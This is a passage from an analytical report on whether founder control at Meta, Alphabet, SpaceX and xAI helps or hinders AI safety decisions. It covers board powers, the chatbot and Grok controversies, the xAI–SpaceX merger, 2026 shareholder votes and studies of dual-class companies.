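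The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the governance measures, and Meta declined to sign.

Companies that accept that chapter must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring systemic risk, and for providing assurance that the controls work. They must also give the responsible people enough resources. Their full frameworks go to the EU's AI Office, so Google and xAI may have given it names that the public versions omit. Meta must meet the Act's requirements by other means, and the European Commission can fine any of the three for breaking them. But none of them has to give its board the power to reverse safety decisions, since the code allows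 another suitable independent body to oversee the risk.

If Meta's California framework gave the board the right to stop a release, and Zuckerberg released a model after the directors had voted to stop it, he would probably breach his duty of obedience as an officer. The board could dismiss him or ask a court to order the model's withdrawal. California's attorney general could seek a penalty because Meta would have failed to follow its framework. If Zuckerberg knew that the release broke the law, Delaware's limits on damages would not protect him, and shareholders could bring a derivative suit for Meta's losses.

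The same conduct at SpaceX would fall within the Texas exception for knowing violations of law, but a shareholder would need 3% of the company to sue on its behalf, while California's attorney general could sue without owning any shares. At either company, if the sentence appeared only in a separate policy, as OpenAI's does, the attorney general would first have to show that the policy was part of the framework.

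A founder could avoid most of this legal trouble by replacing the directors before releasing the model. If the new board approved the release, the company would have followed its framework. The company could also delete the reversal right from the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California's law would therefore expose a founder who ignored the board to penalties and lawsuits, but it would not stop a founder who replaced the board first.

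## What boards and outside shareholders have done in practice

Several public controversies over AI have given directors at these companies a reason to restrain a founder. The best-documented controversies involve chatbots at Meta and xAI. Press reports and court papers describe founders making decisions, safety staff objecting and governments applying pressure, but they contain almost nothing about directors. The directors may have acted without it being reported, since boards meet in private and seldom publish their minutes. Outside shareholders' actions are easier to follow because listed companies must publish vote counts.

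### Meta's chatbot rules for minors

In early 2024 Meta released AI companions, chatbots that can play a friend or a romantic partner. Some of Meta's safety staff objected to the romantic role. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, Meta's global safety head, agreed. Their messages became public two years later, when New Mexico's attorney general filed them in a lawsuit accusing Meta of failing to protect children, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026).

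According to a summary of a February 2024 meeting, also described in the filing, Zuckerberg wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have "racier" conversations. In March, two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. One of them had pushed to let parents turn the chatbots off, but the AI group's managers had refused, "stating Mark decision".

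This evidence is second-hand, since Reuters found no message or memo by Zuckerberg himself among the documents the state cited, and an employee may invoke a chief executive's name to win an argument. Meta accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking". Its spokesman pointed out that the same documents show Zuckerberg directing that younger users not have access to explicit chatbots and that adults not be able to create romantic characters who are under 18. The two sides disagree about how permissive Zuckerberg was, but both say he set the direction.

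In August 2025, Reuters revealed that under Meta's written guidelines, it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to the report, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the guidelines. Meta responded that the passage was an error and that it was changing its policies. A director who had asked beforehand whether the lawyers and policy staff had approved the rules would have heard that they had, so a board that checks only whether management followed its procedure could easily have missed the problem.

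Reuters' account of the New Mexico filing does not mention Meta's directors, so it does not establish whether anyone told them about the staff's objections in 2024 or whether they discussed the guidelines before the press reported on them. In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to AI companions until it had built a new version. By then it had faced a backlash in Congress and was weeks away from a trial, and either could explain the change without any action by the board.

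### Grok's failures and xAI's sole director

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, including some that praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a software change that had been live for 16 hours. It explained the technical fault but did not say who had approved the change or whether any director had reviewed it afterwards.

The second failure lasted longer and followed more warnings. In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X, and users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

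*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin in the Washington Post, draws on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. After leaving his government post in May 2025, Musk spent much of his time at xAI and pressed staff to increase the time people spent talking to Grok. xAI had earlier told staff to skip sexual material when labelling training data so that Grok would not learn to produce it, but it had changed this practice by summer 2025. Safety teams at X repeatedly warned management that the tools could produce illegal images. For most of 2025, xAI's team for preventing major harms had two or three members.

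The evidence that Musk personally had a role in loosening the image restrictions is weaker. In *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, Gold cites one anonymous source who told CNN that Musk "was really unhappy" about limits on Grok's image generator at a meeting some weeks before the scandal. A second source told CNN that staff had consistently raised concerns about inappropriate content, including to Musk. Around the time of the meeting, three people who had worked on safety announced they were leaving. xAI answered CNN with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies", and did not respond to the Post's detailed questions. Musk said publicly that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok and that it would refuse illegal requests.

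xAI first limited image generation to paying users. On 14 January 2026 it announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing, and it applied this to all users, as Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported. The Post found that American users could still make such images in the separate Grok app. xAI also began recruiting more safety staff. Regulators in several countries had started asking questions before the January announcement, and neither the Post nor CNN mentions any action by xAI's board.

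xAI's board may have consisted of Musk alone. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), the contract under which it bought xAI, states that xAI's "sole director" approved the deal. The contract does not name this director, but SpaceX's later filings list Musk as a director of xAI from 2023, so it was almost certainly him. The contract dates from 31 January 2026, about two weeks after the new image restrictions, and does not show how many directors xAI had in July 2025 or at the start of January 2026.

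Musk was apparently xAI's sole director that January, as well as its chief executive and controlling shareholder, so no other director could overrule him. If xAI had copied OpenAI's reversal right then, Musk would have held the power to reverse his own decisions. In the worked example of founder control, the founder would first have to replace some directors, but Musk apparently had none to replace.

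### One controller on both sides of a merger

The sale of xAI to SpaceX tested SpaceX's directors, who could refuse the deal or bargain over the price. Musk controlled both companies, but each had other investors, and a higher price for xAI would leave SpaceX's existing investors with a smaller share of the combined company.

SpaceX's directors unanimously approved the merger with xAI. The contract's account of the approvals does not mention a special committee, a group of directors without a stake in the other side who negotiate on the company's behalf. The merger also needed a majority of SpaceX's shareholder votes, which Musk held. At xAI, it needed a majority of all votes and a separate majority of the votes of preferred stock, the class that start-ups usually sell to investors. Outside investors could block the merger in the separate vote only if they held most of the preferred votes,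 and 750 million of the roughly 2 billion preferred shares were high-vote stock. Neither company required approval from a majority of shareholders other than Musk. Musk signed the contract as xAI's president, and SpaceX's chief financial officer signed for SpaceX.

SpaceX and xAI both took valuation advice from the bank Morgan Stanley. The Wall Street Journal (2026) reported that the bank valued SpaceX at up to $1.26 trillion and xAI at up to $294 billion. SpaceX's board settled on $1 trillion and xAI's on $250 billion. Morgan Stanley did not provide a fairness opinion, which is a formal statement that the price is fair to shareholders. Such opinions are less common when both companies are private.

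Each group of investors' share of the combined company depended on the ratio between the two companies' values. At the top of the bank's ranges, xAI would have made up 294/(1,260 + 294), or 18.9%, of the combined company. At the values the boards chose, it made up 20%, a difference worth about $13.5 billion to xAI's investors in a company valued at $1.25 trillion. This comparison uses only the top of each range, so it cannot show that the price was unfair. According to the Journal, some SpaceX investors thought xAI's investors had received too much.

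At least one SpaceX director, Antonio Gracias, had ties to the seller, xAI. Leaders of his firm, Valor, had become more involved in running xAI during 2025. By the time of SpaceX's share sale, companies tied to xAI had agreed to lease about $20.2 billion of AI infrastructure in deals involving Valor, with guarantees from SpaceX or its affiliates, according to Business Reporter's *IPO-bound SpaceX's board is stacked with Musk empire loyalists*. The unanimous vote is weak evidence that anyone bargained against Musk, though it may have reflected a shared belief in his plan for data centres in orbit.

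A company that sells itself usually gives the buyer written assurances about lawsuits and compliance with the law. In the merger contract, xAI gave SpaceX assurances about its own organisation, its shares and its authority to make the deal, and expressly gave no others. California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission had opened investigations related to Grok's images. SpaceX's directors may have examined these problems in other ways, but they did not get a contractual promise about them. The merger closed two days after the companies signed.

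The D&O Diary's *The SpaceX xAI Merger* (2026) contrasts this process with a merger of two listed companies under one controller. That would ordinarily involve an independent committee, outside advisers, fairness opinions and detailed disclosure, and would probably lead to a lawsuit. The article also notes that xAI was incorporated in Nevada, where approval by a committee of disinterested directors creates a presumption that the controller did nothing wrong. Musk was xAI's only director, so the company would have had to appoint someone else before it could form such a committee.

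SpaceX handled its next proposed merger differently. In October 2026 Musk said combining SpaceX with Tesla would be a "good idea", and SpaceX disclosed that its board had formed a special committee to consider it, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. Tesla formed a committee too. Betz reported in December that the talks had ended when the committees could not agree on a valuation.

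Musk did not get a merger he had spoken in favour of, but the objection may have come from Tesla's committee rather than from SpaceX's directors. He has far less voting power at Tesla than at SpaceX, with 20% of Tesla's votes according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. SpaceX has not announced a comparable committee for decisions about Grok.

### Alphabet's founders and committees

The founders' best-known intervention in Google's AI products came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Pichai had brought Page and Brin into meetings about the company's AI strategy, where they approved plans to add more chatbot features to the search engine. Neither held an executive post at the time, but they used their influence to speed up products. The meetings predated the first Gemini model, so they do not show how the founders would respond to a warning about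 a dangerous model.

Alphabet's founders could act formally through the board's Executive Committee, which consists of Page, Brin and Pichai, with Page as chair. The committee did not meet in 2025, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. The audit committee met 13 times that year. The Risk and Compliance Committee, which Alphabet created in October, met once.

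These figures suggest that the founders were not using the Executive Committee to review releases in 2025. They do not show whether the founders or the board have ever delayed a Gemini release, because Page and Brin can phone Pichai directly and the full board could have discussed a model at any of its meetings.

### Shareholder votes in 2026

Meta's shareholders voted on 27 May 2026 and Alphabet's on 5 June. SpaceX listed a week later, so it had no comparable vote that season. The counts below, in millions of votes, come from Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) and the analysis of Alphabet's meeting. Support means votes in favour as a percentage of votes for, votes against and abstentions.

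| Proposal | For | Against | Support | Estimated support without Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: one vote per share | 1,312.7 | 3,647.7 | 26.4% | 84.9% |
| Meta: publish results by share class | 998.8 | 3,964.0 | 20.1% | 64.6% |
| Meta: report on oversight of AI data use | 503.7 | 4,446.9 | 10.1% | 32.6% |
| Meta: data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 327.5 | 4,629.4 | 6.6% | 21.2% |
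| Alphabet: one vote per share | 3,847 | 8,503 | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Alphabet: report on oversight of AI data use | 1,511 | 10,807 | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: report on AI-generated misinformation | 1,146 | 11,180 | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: add AI oversight to the audit committee's charter | 461 | 11,863 | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet: report on water use and AI | 185 | 12,131 | 1.5% | 4.6% |

Neither company publishes results by share class, so the last column is an estimate. It assumes that holders of Class B shares cast all of their Class B votes against every proposal. If *F* is the number of votes in favour, *T* the total including abstentions and *B* the number of Class B votes, then estimated support among the other votes is

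*F* / (*T* − *B*).

For Meta's equal-vote proposal, *T* is 4,968.7 million and *B* is 3,423.1 million, so the other shares cast 1,545.6 million votes. Of these, 1,312.7 million (84.9%) were in favour.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* calls this method conservative, but the method gives the highest Class A support consistent with the vote count. If some Class B holders didn't vote or voted in favour, Class A support was lower. This hardly matters at Meta, because Zuckerberg owns nearly all of the Class B shares, according to the supporting statement in *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, an entry in the shareholder proposal database run by PRI, an investor network.

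At Alphabet it matters more, because people other than Page and Brin own about 88 million Class B shares. The founders have about 7,474 million votes between them. If they cast all of them against the equal-vote proposal, support among everyone else was 3,847/(12,370 − 7,474), or 79%, however the other Class B holders voted. The 96% estimate covers a slightly different group because it leaves out all the Class B shares, including those of early investors and directors who may side with the founders.

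Most outside votes favoured giving each share an equal vote. Supporters of these proposals claimed 88% outside support at Meta and 98% at Alphabet in 2025, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* and *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Both boards have still kept their share structures. Alphabet's board responded in 2026 that its structure gives the company strategic flexibility and that other safeguards protect shareholders.

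Meta's outside shareholders could not have passed the equal-vote proposal even if they had all supported it. Class A shares carried 1,758.0 million of the 5,181.1 million votes present at the meeting, or 33.9%. Brokers held 212.9 million of those shares for clients who had given no instructions, so they could not vote them on the proposal. With those shares excluded from both totals, Class A support could have reached at most 31.1%. At Alphabet, support from every shareholder except the founders would have reached about 40% of the votes counted. The proposals were also only requests, so a majority would not by itself have changed either company's share structure.

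The AI proposals, by contrast, would all have failed even without the Class B votes. Because the estimates are upper limits, this conclusion holds regardless of how Class B holders actually voted. The founders' votes only made the defeats larger. Many large investors apparently saw little value in another report, or trusted management to handle the subject.

The proposal on Alphabet's audit committee came closest to addressing the board's role in AI, and at most 11.5% of the votes outside Class B supported it. The board replied that it already had technical expertise and had created the Risk and Compliance Committee. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats that committee as a possible response to the proposal, but Alphabet had agreed to create it when it settled an antitrust lawsuit. None of the proposals at either meeting would have given directors a new right to stop a model, so the votes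 are weak evidence of whether outside investors would support such a right.

A founder's votes can keep a director on the board even when most outside investors oppose him. At Meta, shareholders withheld 858.6 million votes from John Elkann, one of the twelve candidates, but he kept his seat. If all the Class B votes went to him, 55.6% of the other votes cast were withheld. John Hennessy, who chairs Alphabet's board, won 85% of the vote, but only about 54% by an estimate that excludes Class B votes.

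### Objections to SpaceX's share sale

Investors can influence a company without votes before it goes public, because they can refuse to buy its shares. Several groups tried to use this influence on SpaceX in May and June 2026.

One letter dealt directly with AI safety. Former OpenAI employees Steven Adler and Page Hedley, along with several non-profits including Encode AI and The Midas Project, warned prospective investors of "unpriced risks" from xAI, WIRED reported. Hedley considered xAI's safety practices the worst among frontier developers "nearly across the board". The letter cited xAI's small safety team and Grok's sexualised images, which had led at least 37 American attorneys general to demand action.

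The signatories wanted SpaceX to disclose whether it would keep developing frontier models, because it had agreed to sell much of its computing capacity to Anthropic. If so, they wanted a public plan for safety and governance. They acknowledged some progress, including a wider agreement to let the US government test xAI's models before release. SpaceX did not immediately respond to WIRED.

Investor groups focused on shareholders' rights and financial disclosure. The Council of Institutional Investors had objected that Musk's super-voting shares had no expiry date, and overseers of investment funds had complained that only he could remove himself. In May, SOC Investment Group, which advises union-linked pension funds, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to review SpaceX's financial disclosures and its auditor's independence. It also warned investors about the company's valuation and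 governance, according to Law360's *Activist Warns SpaceX Investors Over Valuation, Governance*.

SOC wrote to the SEC again on 16 June, after the listing. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports SOC's complaint that SpaceX had not disclosed that most of xAI's co-founders left between February and late March. SpaceX had also left out Musk's statement in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SOC argued that these events might have reduced the value of the business SpaceX had bought. SOC owned no SpaceX shares, so it could appeal only to the regulator and other investors. SpaceX did not immediately reply, and the SEC declined to comment on a specific company.

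Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the SEC on 10 June to delay SpaceX's IPO. She wanted the company to explain its valuation and the risks of Musk's control more clearly, and to drop mandatory arbitration so that shareholders could still go to court, according to the committee's *Warren Calls on SEC to Delay SpaceX IPO* (2026). She also objected to changes in the rules of major stock indexes. Index funds automatically buy the shares in their index, so their managers cannot reject a company over its governance. If these funds have to buy SpaceX, fewer investors are free to bargain with it.

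The SEC did not delay the sale, and SpaceX listed two days after Warren's letter, raising $75 billion. It kept Musk's protection from removal, its arbitration provisions and its ban on class actions. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* reports that lawyers expect shareholders to challenge the last two in court. Investors may have demanded a lower price because of these terms, but enough accepted them for the sale to succeed.

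xAI's new safety framework took effect on 30 June, 18 days after the listing. It provided part of the public plan that Adler, Hedley and the non-profits had requested, though there is no evidence that their letter prompted it, and it still left open who decides on a release.

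## Whether founder control can make safety decisions better

Most votes cast by outside shareholders at Meta and Alphabet have favoured giving every share an equal vote, and investor groups objected to Musk's power at SpaceX. These critics were mainly defending shareholders' interests. Their reforms would not necessarily make AI models safer, because a founder whom investors cannot dismiss may be more willing than investors to give up revenue for safety.

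### The case for a secure founder

Suppose tests show that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and better safeguards would take six months. At a company without a controlling shareholder, a chief executive who waits will report two weak quarters while rivals release models. If the share price falls, investors may campaign to replace the directors, which gives the directors a reason to dismiss the chief executive first. Zuckerberg or Musk could accept the same delay without risking his job.

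Goshen and Hamdani's *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016) offers a general theory of why founders want this security. A founder's "idiosyncratic vision" is a sincere belief that a particular strategy will earn more than the market rate of return, including the parts of that belief the founder cannot prove to outsiders. When a project runs late, investors cannot easily tell whether it has met a temporary obstacle or the founder is incompetent, so they want the power to end it. The founder wants control so that the project can continue despite investors' doubts. If the founder is right, all shareholders gain in proportion to their shares.

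Goshen and Hamdani's main example is Henry Ford, who quarrelled with investors over when a product was ready. The investors who controlled his first car company wanted to sell cars immediately, while Ford insisted on perfecting the design, and they eventually shut the company down. At his second company, he again resisted going straight into production, and the investors replaced him. He kept control of the third, the Ford Motor Company, which became one of the great successes of American business. But the investors who replaced Ford were not obviously wrong, because his successor renamed the second company Cadillac and successfully produced the car Ford had designed. Goshen and Hamdani use the story to show why founders value control and do not claim that founders are always right.

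Google's founders made a similar argument to investors in 2004. In the *Founders' IPO Letter*, Page wrote that outside pressure too often leads companies to sacrifice long-term opportunities to meet quarterly expectations. He promised that Google would do good things for the world "even if we forgo some short term gains", and wrote that the dual-class structure would help Google meet its responsibility to the world. Google's *2011 Founders' Letter*, published in 2012, gave Android as an example of patience. The first phone took more than three years to ship, and the operating system took another three to become widely used. Zuckerberg (2012), in *Facebook IPO*, told investors that Facebook made money to build better services, rather than the other way round.

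A founder who meant all this could hold back a profitable model for a year. But the letters are promises to investors, not evidence of later conduct, and the independence they describe can also encourage risk-taking. The 2004 letter promised that Google would "not shy away from high-risk, high-reward projects" and would, for example, fund a project with a 10% chance of earning a billion dollars. That policy is sensible when failure costs only the money invested, but less reassuring when failure could harm people outside the company.

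Economists disagree about how short-sighted stock markets are. Goshen and Hamdani cite models and studies that support the idea that markets are short-sighted, but acknowledge that it is controversial. Some evidence suggests that dual-class shares reduce short-term market pressure. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) cites a 2016 study by Jordan, Kim and Liu in which dual-class companies had fewer institutional investors who trade in and out quickly.

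Shareholders can also make mistakes or have conflicts of interest. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Against Mandatory Sunset for Dual Class Firms* (2019) draws on a theory in which the resulting losses are called "principal costs", while losses from managers running a company badly or for their own benefit are called "agency costs". Investors in an AI company would incur principal costs if they forced out a chief executive over a delay that later proved wise. They are especially likely to misjudge such a delay because the company may have to keep secret the alarming test results that prompted it.

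Goshen and Hamdani's theory supports only some safety delays, because it assumes that the founder and investors both want the highest return and disagree about how to get it. That covers a founder who delays a model because an accident would ruin the company, but not one who permanently gives up profit to protect people outside the company, since the other shareholders never recover that profit.

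Founder control also does not protect a company from competitors. Page and Brin had no reason to fear a shareholder revolt when they helped speed up Google's AI products after ChatGPT's release. A founder whom shareholders cannot remove can ignore poor quarterly results, but may care more than any investor about losing the race to build the most capable AI.

### Errors that nobody can correct

Voting control protects a founder's bad decisions as well as good ones. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware's Dual Class Dilemma* argues that directors often don't correct the costly decisions of dual-class controllers. It cites an acquisition by Uber, whose directors failed to look into research, done before the deal closed, on the theft of Google's intellectual property. Uber later fired its key hire from Google and settled Google's claims with shares worth $245 million. This case involved a breach of the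 law as well as a bad investment, but boards at companies without a controller also overlook warnings.

A board that can stop releases can catch dangerous models that a founder misses, even if the board is worse at recognising them. Suppose, using invented figures, that the founder misses 20% of dangerous models and the board misses 30%. If their mistakes are unrelated and either can stop a release, only 6% of dangerous models will get past both (0.2 × 0.3). However, more safe models will be delayed. If the founder wrongly holds back 10% of safe models and the board 20%, together they will hold back 28%. A founder who can replace the directors can cancel the safety benefit of a second opinion, and so can one who appoints directors who miss the same dangers.

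Bebchuk and Kastiel (2018), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, focus on the incentives of founders who hold a majority of the votes but a small part of the equity. The managers of a widely held company also own little of it, but shareholders can replace them. Nobody can replace a majority owner, but that owner bears most of the loss from a bad decision. A founder with most of the votes and little equity can't be replaced and bears only a small part of the loss. Bebchuk and Kastiel call such a founder a small-minority controller if the stake is below 15%.

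Suppose a decision would reduce the company's value by Δ*V* but give the controller a private benefit worth *B*, which other shareholders do not receive. It could be money from a related business, or fame. A controller who owns a fraction *α* of the company bears only *α*Δ*V* of the loss, and so gains from the decision whenever

Δ*V* < *B*/*α*.

A controller who owns 25% of the company would accept a loss of up to $400 million in its value in exchange for a private benefit of $100 million. One who owns 5% would accept a loss of up to $2 billion. As the stake shrinks, harmful decisions become more attractive to the controller and can cost everyone else more.

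Zuckerberg, with about 13% of Meta, is a small-minority controller. For the same $100 million benefit, he would accept a company loss of up to about $770 million. Page's and Brin's Class B shares amount to about 6% of Alphabet, so their combined limit is roughly $1.6 billion, or less if they also own Class C shares. Musk owns 42% to 48% of SpaceX, depending on which shares are counted, so his limit is below $240 million. By this measure, Musk has the strongest financial reason of the four to avoid losses at his company. Yet the Future of Life Institute's experts gave xAI the worst grades of the three developers. A large stake gives a founder reason to protect shareholders' money, but much of the damage from an unsafe model may fall on other people.

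Founders can also use their votes to reduce the stake they need to keep control. In 2016 Zuckerberg used his votes to approve a Facebook plan that would have let him sell two-thirds of his shares and keep control with about 4% of the company. Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017. When Google proposed its non-voting shares in 2012, a committee of independent directors considered the idea for 15 months and recommended it. The company's chief legal officer then told shareholders he expected the proposal to pass, because Page, Brin and chairman Eric Schmidt had most of the votes and supported it.

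### How a small stake magnifies a founder's values

Bebchuk and Kastiel's formula can also favour caution. Suppose withholding a dangerous model loses shareholders money but gives the founder the satisfaction of having protected the public. If the founder's stake is small, other shareholders bear most of the loss. The same incentive that is a problem for investors could then make the public safer.

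In the earlier example of a risky release, the company's value *V* was $1 trillion, the gain *G* was $20 billion and the possible harm to other people *H* was $10 trillion. Shareholders gain on average if the probability of disaster *p* is below *G*/*V*, or 2%, but society as a whole gains only if *p* is below *G*/(*V* + *H*), or about 0.18%.

Now suppose that the founder owns a fraction *α* of the company, gets a private benefit *B* from the release, and minds each dollar of harm to others as much as losing *w* dollars personally. The founder prefers to release the model if

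*α*(*G* − *pV*) + *B* > *wpH*,

which means that the highest risk the founder will accept is

*p* = (*αG* + *B*)/(*αV* + *wH*).

The table gives this limit for stakes of 4% (which Facebook's abandoned plan would have allowed), 13% (Zuckerberg's) and 45% (close to Musk's). The motives are invented and do not describe Zuckerberg or Musk.

| What the founder cares about | 4% stake | 13% stake | 45% stake |
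|---|---|---|---|
| Only the value of the shares | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| The shares, and $2.6 billion worth of fame from the release | 8.5% | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| The shares, and harm to others at ten cents per dollar | 0.08% | 0.23% | 0.62% |

A founder who cares only about the shares accepts the same risk as other shareholders, regardless of stake size. With a 4% stake, a founder who wants fame would accept more than four times the shareholders' risk limit of 2%, while one who cares about harm would be even more cautious than society's interest requires. A larger stake brings both closer to the shareholders' limit. Because dual-class shares let a founder keep control with a small stake, they make safety depend more on the founder's character, about which investors and the public have little reliable information.

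The formula treats every dollar as equally important to the founder, but someone whose fortune is almost entirely in one company may dread its collapse more than the average loss suggests. Bebchuk and Kastiel mention a related argument, that majority owners may be too cautious because they have so much at stake. A founder with a small percentage of a very large company can still have most of his wealth in it, so this fear could restrain Zuckerberg as well as Musk, but only from risks that threaten the company.

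### What the studies of dual-class companies measured

Researchers have compared many dual-class companies, mostly to find out whether the structure costs outside shareholders money. In *Extreme Governance*, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) compiled a comprehensive list of such companies in the United States and found that a company's value was higher where insiders (directors and officers) held more of the equity and lower where they held more of the votes. Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument predicts this pattern.

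The founders of weaker companies might be more determined to keep control, so the pattern does not prove that extra votes reduce value. Gompers and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using outside factors that predict whether a company has dual-class shares but should not affect its value directly. The estimated effects were similar in size but less statistically significant, so the evidence that extra votes cause lower value is weaker than the evidence for the pattern.

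Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, looked for decisions that might explain the lower value. They studied 2,440 yearly observations of 503 American companies from 1995 to 2003. On average, insiders had 66.8% of the votes and 39.4% of the equity. At companies with a wider gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the equity, chief executives received higher pay, acquisitions that reduced shareholder value were more common, and large increases in capital spending added less to shareholder value.

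The study's fourth result was that an extra dollar of company cash was worth about four cents less to outside shareholders for each one-point rise in the ratio of insiders' percentage of the votes to their percentage of the equity. If the ratio had no effect, a result at least this strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. The average ratio in the sample was 2.2. Musk's is below 2 and Zuckerberg's is about 4.6, which puts Meta well outside the study's typical range.

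The result on capital spending is the most obviously relevant to AI, since data centres affect how large a model a company can train. But a company that wastes money on computing may still test its models carefully before releasing them.

Dual-class companies may also become less efficient with age. Bebchuk and Kastiel argued in 2017 that a founder's special insight matters most when a company is young, while the drawbacks of permanent control grow as the business matures and the founder sells shares. Cremers and colleagues tested this prediction on American companies that listed between 1980 and 2019. They matched dual-class companies with similar single-class ones and compared them using Tobin's *Q*, the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets.

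At the end of the year in which they listed, dual-class companies had a *Q* that averaged 14% higher than that of single-class companies. This premium disappeared over time, and after about seven to nine years they traded at a discount. The initial premium was higher where a founder was still a senior manager or chair, especially if the founder was relatively young. The later fall was sharper where the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the equity had widened. Only about 20% of the companies gave up their dual-class shares within ten years, so most still had them when the average company began to trade at a discount.

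Google has been listed for 22 years and Facebook for 14, both well beyond that age. Page and Brin also have more control than they did at the listing. They now have about 52.7% of the votes, whereas in 2004 Google expected the two of them and Schmidt together to have 37.6% after it listed. SpaceX listed only in June 2026, but it dates from 2002, so it is hardly young in the sense that matters to the theory. In any case, an average across many industries cannot show whether a particular founder's judgement has declined.

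Cremers and colleagues warn that their results have another possible explanation. Companies that investors already value highly may be able to insist on dual-class shares when they list, and then lose their high valuation for unrelated reasons. The discount would then reflect normal ageing rather than harm from the founder's votes.

Differences in board independence also complicate the comparison. Li and Zaiats, in *Corporate governance and firm value at dual class firms*, used 1,309 yearly observations from 1996 to 2006 and found that boards and their committees were less independent at dual-class companies than at others. Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX all have majority-independent boards, so some of the problems in the older samples may be less severe at these companies.

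The main outcomes in these studies are financial, and a safer company could score worse on them. Meta's market value might fall if it withheld a profitable but dangerous model, even though the public would be better off, and might rise if it released the model and no accident followed. Research on safety violations, pollution or lawbreaking at founder-controlled companies would be more relevant, particularly if it measured harm to outsiders rather than fines. Even that research would have trouble measuring the risk of rare catastrophes, because a reckless company can go years without one.

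### What a shareholder majority would want

Giving every share one vote would affect the three companies very differently. Zuckerberg would fall to about 13% of the votes. If Alphabet's Class A and Class B shares had one vote each and Class C still had none, Page and Brin's Class B shares would give them a combined 11% or so. Musk would still have close to a majority. With the 48.4% stake he disclosed in August 2026, he would win any ordinary vote if holders of more than about 3% of SpaceX's shares did not vote.

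At Meta and Alphabet, control would pass to investors, whose views on safety would matter more. Diversified funds would bear part of any damage to the wider economy, as McRitchie argued in his suit against Meta's leaders. A fund that owned the same percentage of every listed company would gain from the release only if the risk was below 1%, assuming a tenth of the $10 trillion harm in the example fell on the other companies it owned. That is half the limit for an investor who owns only the AI company, but more than five times the limit for society. Deaths, injuries and damage to public institutions would have little effect on the fund's accounts.

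Fund managers would also have trouble acting on such a calculation, because they do not see confidential test results and shareholders elect directors rather than vote on releases. The ruling against McRitchie also made clear that directors could not put the funds' other holdings first. A hedge fund that plans to sell its shares within a year might press for an early release, since any harm might appear only after it had sold.

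The 2026 votes give little sign that outside investors would demand stricter oversight. Estimates that exclude Class B votes put outside support at Meta at 85% for equal voting rights, but at most 33% for any of the AI proposals. Many investors therefore wanted more power over the company but not those particular measures.

The record also does not suggest that founders have protected the public from impatient investors. In the best-documented disputes, Zuckerberg reportedly wanted looser rules for chatbots and Musk reportedly objected to limits on Grok's image generator. There are few such cases, and reporters hear more about staff who lose an argument over safety than about a founder who quietly cancels a product. OpenAI has delayed releasing models without having a controlling founder, but a nonprofit appoints its directors, so the company is not an example of ordinary shareholder control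 either.

If Meta's shares had carried equal voting rights, directors who agreed with the child safety staff in the chatbot dispute could have overruled Zuckerberg without expecting him to remove them with his votes alone. But they would still have needed to hear about the dispute, and they would have answered to investors who profit when people spend more time on Meta's products.

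## Checks that a founder's votes cannot undo

Equal voting rights would shift control from the founder to investors. A company could instead leave the founder's votes intact but have a few people whom those votes cannot remove, such as the members of a safety committee or the trustees of an outside body.

People who oversee a founder's safety decisions are an effective check only if the founder cannot appoint them, remove them or abolish their role. A founder who appoints them can pick people who agree with him. If he can remove them, he can replace them when they disagree with him. If he can abolish the body or take away its powers, its membership hardly matters. Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee meets only the last of these conditions, because the antitrust settlement protects the committee but not its members.

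### Meta's privacy committee

Meta already has a board committee whose members Zuckerberg cannot freely remove. The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) required Facebook, as Meta was then called, to create a privacy committee of independent directors. The order settled allegations that Facebook had violated a 2012 FTC privacy order, including by misleading users about how far they could control their data. The FTC said the committee would end Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over decisions affecting users' privacy.

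Meta's board can add or remove members of the privacy committee only if a separate nominating committee, which also consists of independent directors, recommends it. The board also needs the nominating committee's recommendation for every director candidate it puts forward for election.

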